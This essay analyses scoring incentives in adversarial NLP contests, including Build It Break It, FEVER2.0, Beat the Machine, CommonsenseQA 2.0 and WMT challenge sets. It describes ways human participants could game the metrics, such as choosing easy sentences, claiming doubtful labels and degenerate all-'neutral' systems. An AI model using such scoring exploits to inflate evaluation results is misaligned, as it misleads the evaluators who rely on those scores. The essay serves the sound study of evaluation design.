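The organisers weighted a breaker's success against each system, apparently by the system's F1 on the original sentences the breaker had picked. A breaker could raise this weight by picking originals that the systems already handled well. Utrecht's average weight was 0.84 and Melbourne's was 0.75, so at the same break rate Utrecht would score 12% more points.

The weight also favoured breaks in which the system got the original right and the edited sentence wrong over the reverse, although the contest's definition of a break treated the two equally. Suppose a breaker submits 50 pairs, and a system gets every original wrong and every edited sentence right. The break rate is 100%, but the system's F1 on the originals is zero, so the breaker's score against that system is also zero. If the system instead gets every original right and every edited sentence wrong,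 the break rate is still 100%, and the score is as high as it can be.

Mahler and colleagues note that the rules allowed edits that made a sentence easier to classify, but almost all of their own edits made it harder. They don't connect this choice with the score. A team that sets out to fool a system would probably make the same choice under any scoring rule.

Breakers could only guess which originals were easy, because they had not seen the systems' answers. Sentences of plain praise or plain criticism would usually have been a safe guess. Still, a high weight is weak evidence that a team chose sentences because they were easy. VTeX's average weight was 0.83, almost as high as Utrecht's, but its edits broke so few systems that the weight hardly helped its score.

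The formula that Ettinger and colleagues published would have removed the incentive, because it uses accuracy on the development sentences, which breakers can't influence. The organisers could also have assigned the originals at random, but that would have made the breakers' work much harder, since Ohio State already had trouble finding sentences that suited the constructions it wanted to test.

### Claiming doubtful label changes

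Scoring used the breakers' own labels, and no check could cancel them. Since the systems often gave both sentences in a pair the same answer, a breaker who was unsure whether an edit had reversed the sentiment could expect to gain by saying it had.

Of Ohio State's 99 pairs, 87 changed the label. This fits the incentive, but it also fits an honest interest in edits that reverse a judgement. At least one of the team's choices worked against its own score. The pair with "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" would have broken all six systems instead of none if the team had labelled that sentence positive, which would have been defensible. The team could have predicted this fairly well, since a simple system was likely to react to "worst movies".

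If someone other than the breaker checks the labels, the breaker gains much less from submitting mislabelled inputs, particularly if rejected inputs also lower the breaker's score, as they did in FEVER2.0.

### Builders who get both sentences wrong

A builder could lower its break rate by getting more sentences wrong. A system that answers "neutral" to every sentence gets both sentences wrong in every pair, so its break rate is zero, the best possible result. Its F1 is also zero, the worst possible result, because it never correctly identifies a positive or negative sentence. If the organisers had ranked builders on break rate alone, this system would have won.

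Mahler and colleagues noticed a milder version of this in two systems, which had low break rates on Ohio State's pairs but also some of the lowest F1 scores. They regard the systems' neutral answers as errors, and nothing suggests that a builder planned them. In the sample predictions that Ettinger and colleagues print, only RNTN, a system the organisers added themselves, gives neutral answers.

Those neutral answers didn't always help RNTN. It got the original "unexpected delight" sentence right but answered "neutral" to the version with "thrill", which caused a break. In Melbourne's reordered "meaty and muscular" pair, it got the original wrong and answered "neutral" to the second sentence. Because both answers were wrong, the pair didn't count as a break. It would have counted as one if RNTN had correctly answered "negative" to the second sentence.

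A system that always chose the wrong label would have had a break rate of zero, even if the organisers had rejected any answer other than "positive" or "negative".

Although the organisers shuffled the sentences, a dishonest builder could also have matched up the two halves of a pair, which usually share most of their words, and always given them opposite labels. The second measure, F1, would not have stopped this. Whenever the edit had changed the label, the system would get both halves right or both wrong, and neither result is a break. Only Ohio State's 12 label-preserving pairs would then have broken the system. Every system broke on at least 68 of the team's 99 pairs, so clearly no builder did this. Organisers can prevent it by running the systems themselves, one sentence at a time.

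Some teams were both builders and breakers, which gave them a reason to write inputs that their own system could handle. Melbourne did the opposite in 2017, when it trained its breaker program against a network it had entered as a builder. In FEVER2.0, Columbia's team, CUNLP, entered as both builder and breaker, and its own claims counted towards its resilience score. Organisers can remove the incentive by leaving a team's inputs out of its own builder score.

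### The limits on breakers in FEVER2.0

Potency was also a rate, so breakers in FEVER2.0 still had a reason to submit only their best work. TMLab won with far fewer claims than CUNLP. But Thorne and colleagues describe several limits that 2017 breakers had not faced.

The claims had to be new. Without this rule, a breaker could have searched the original dataset for claims that the systems got wrong and submitted those, including any with faulty labels. Breakers could still alter an existing claim. CUNLP, for example, changed dates such as "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005". The systems' average FEVER score on its 94 accepted claims of this type was 27.53%.

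Another rule let breakers test only two samples of 50 claims a day, so a team would need ten days to test the full 1,000 it could enter. The results were also noisy, because a system's score on only 50 claims could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The rule slowed trial and error but didn't prevent it.

Kim and Allan, the team NbAuzDrLqg, tested their ideas before submitting and report results for five trial claims on seven systems. The systems gave the right label in 14 of the 35 cases, but only once with the right evidence, when one of them confirmed that Borneo is larger than Crete. Kim and Allan caution that the claims may have had other valid evidence. Their final submission has no category for simple size comparisons like the one about Borneo. They may have dropped the category because a system could handle it, but they don't give a reason.

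Organisers who worry about trial and error can strictly limit the number of attempts. *WinoGAViL* (2022) describes a game about associations between words and images in which a player gets only one chance to trick the model. This is meant to motivate the player without making the collected data depend too heavily on one model's weaknesses. But players also learn less about the model, so they may miss some of its more interesting faults.

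### Equal numbers of each label

Papelo would have come second, but it submitted only NotEnoughInfo claims, and the rules required a set to have equal numbers of each label. The organisers judged 91% of its claims correct, and its potency of 64.79% was just below TMLab's.

NotEnoughInfo claims need no evidence, so a breaker who writes only these claims can't list the wrong sentences as evidence or leave out valid ones. This may partly explain Papelo's high correctness rate, but the overview doesn't say why the team used only this label.

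The stronger reason to exclude the set is that it barely measures how well a system checks facts. A program that answered "NotEnoughInfo" to everything would get a perfect score on it. Of two systems that did equally well on a balanced set, the one that gave that answer more readily would score higher on this one. The eight systems seem to have differed a lot in how readily they gave it. On 18 accepted NotEnoughInfo claims from Kim and Allan's team, their average score was 76.39%, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

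The requirement led teams to write extra claims just to balance their sets. Kim and Allan had 63 Supported, 74 Refuted and 36 NotEnoughInfo claims from their six types of difficult claim. They then added 30 NotEnoughInfo claims that they describe as "not particularly adversarial". The annotators judged 12 of these and accepted all 12.

The 12 balancing claims made the team's work look more careful and its claims look easier. By Kim and Allan's count, the organisers accepted 61 of the team's 101 claims, or 60%. Without the balancing claims, they would have accepted 49 of 89, or 55%. But the systems earned about two thirds of their points on the team's test claims from the 18 accepted NotEnoughInfo claims, which probably included these 12. The two effects roughly cancel out in the team's potency, which was officially 51.54% and would have been between 51% and 54% without the balancing claims.

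So the team probably gained nothing by adding them, and they made its overall result harder to interpret. Kim and Allan say the systems "totally fail" on their difficult claims, which is only a slight exaggeration, since the systems scored about 8% on the test claims outside that group of 18.

TMLab also wrote extra claims for balance, in its case Supported ones. Organisers could make such claims unnecessary by letting breakers submit any mixture of labels, calculating the failure rate for each label separately and averaging the three rates. A set with only one label would get zero for the other two. Organisers would still need to set a minimum number of claims per label, because otherwise a handful of claims could decide a third of the score.

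### Paying for errors

Contests that pay individual writers give clearer evidence of how people respond to incentives, because the organisers could change the rules and watch what happened. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) paid crowd workers to find web pages that a classifier mislabelled. One classifier detected hate speech so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it. The workers looked for existing pages instead of writing new text, but the organisers still had to decide which failures were real.

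A worker earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each classifier error. Judges the researchers trusted decided what each page contained. In the first version, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for that decision, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then changed the task to show workers the classifier's answer immediately and give them provisional points, which became permanent if the judges agreed.

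This made the game more engaging but led to two problems. Some workers submitted random addresses and always insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues call this cheating and report a significant number of attempts. The payments made it tempting, because a single false claim that the judges accepted could earn as much as submitting 250 addresses at the basic rate, and the paper mentions no fine for a rejected claim.

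Other workers followed the rules but found errors that mattered less to the researchers, who cared most about hateful pages that the classifier had missed. Hate speech made up less than 0.1% of web pages, so harmless pages that the classifier had flagged were far easier to find. The researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the software could quickly reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged.

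They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for an error the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence, and less for an error at 75%. This rewards difficult breaks better than the 2017 weight did, because it depends on the page in question and not on which other pages the worker has chosen. But it makes the judges' accuracy even more important. If a page is obviously harmless, the classifier will probably be confident and right, so a judge who mistakenly calls the page hateful triggers the largest payment.

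The final design seems to have worked. The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample that people checked, which was spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

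### Penalties for bad questions

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players wrote yes-or-no questions or statements for an AI model. The game suggested a topic, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of". One player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The player saw the model's answer and marked it right or wrong. Other players later answered the question independently.

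| What happened | Points for the writer |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | +5 |
| The model was wrong and the question used the suggested phrase | another +4 |
| The model was wrong and the question used the suggested topic | another +4 |
| The model was right | +3 |
| The quality check discarded the question | −3 |
| The quality check settled on a different answer from the writer's | −2 |

Players earned $4.40 for every 300 points, so the maximum for one question, 13 points, was worth about 19 cents. The bonuses steered what people wrote about. In the final dataset, 98.3% of the questions use the suggested topic and 85.6% use the suggested phrase.

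Players could apparently score more by falsely claiming that the model was wrong, although Talmor and colleagues say that the two-point deduction prevents such claims. If a question uses both the topic and the phrase and the model answers it correctly, an honest player gets 3 points. A player who says that the model was wrong gets 13 and loses 2 when the others disagree, which leaves 11. Unless the game also took back the original 13 points, which the paper doesn't mention, the deduction would have to exceed 10 points for the honest player to score more. The paper also doesn't report how often players made false claims.

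The researchers also protected the dataset by keeping questions only from players who had answered at least 60% of test questions correctly when checking other people's work, and who had fewer than 30% of their own questions discarded. They selected 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players had written. The other 90% weren't necessarily bad, because removing a player also removed that player's good questions.

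Talmor and colleagues note that malicious players could also have copied obscure facts from the web, such as "Lobsters taste with their feet". They searched Google for each question and removed 421 that closely matched text in the results. Some of those players may have already known the fact, but the filter checked only for matching text.

To stop players from reusing the same trick, the researchers retrained the model five times on the questions collected so far. Over that period, the best of the other models they tested fell from 74% to 66% accuracy on the new questions. Players probably had to write harder questions as the model improved, and those questions were harder for other models too.

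After Talmor and colleagues introduced the three-point deduction and began sending players daily notices about questions that had failed the check, agreement between writers and checkers rose by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions also became easier, with one model's accuracy rising from 66% to almost 70%. The researchers think players became reluctant to write questions that might be too difficult for the checkers. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two periods with no control group, and it can't separate the effect of the notices from that of the deduction.

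If they are right, a penalty for rejected inputs discourages some difficult but fair inputs as well as bad ones. FEVER2.0's correctness rate may have had the same effect on its breakers. A breaker who expects the judges to misread a subtle claim has a reason to leave it out, even if its label is correct.

### Breakers without a ranking

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) still uses the word "breakers" but has largely removed the competition between them. Its 2025 evaluation task tested metrics, which are programs that score the quality of translations. Breakers wrote collections of difficult examples, called challenge sets, and sent them by July 17 to the organisers, who added them to the main test data. The builders then ran their metrics on all the data, and each breaker received and analysed the metrics' scores on its own examples. WMT kept the same three rounds in 2026, with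 a deadline of July 16.

Neither year's task description includes a breaker score or ranking, so a breaker gains no points by submitting only the examples most likely to cause failures or by choosing a doubtful label. Breakers can also study topics that scoring by failure rate would discourage. One example challenge set that WMT lists for 2026 covers low-quality translations, empty strings and language variants. Such a set can be useful even if the metrics handle much of it well, because it helps map their strengths and weaknesses.

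The descriptions also mention no outside check on the examples. Breakers supply the source text, the translations and, if they wish, reference translations, and then interpret the results themselves. In this respect they have even more control than the 2017 breakers, whose breaks the organisers counted. Breakers aren't ranked, but they may still want striking results for a paper, which would give them a reason to judge their own examples generously.

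The existing limits are mostly practical. In 2026, WMT introduced a maximum of one million tokens per breaker to help builders whose systems need a lot of computing power. Builders may also skip any unofficial language pair that their systems don't support. A metric's results on the challenge sets may therefore cover only some of the languages that breakers submitted, so a comparison of two metrics has to use the examples that both scored.
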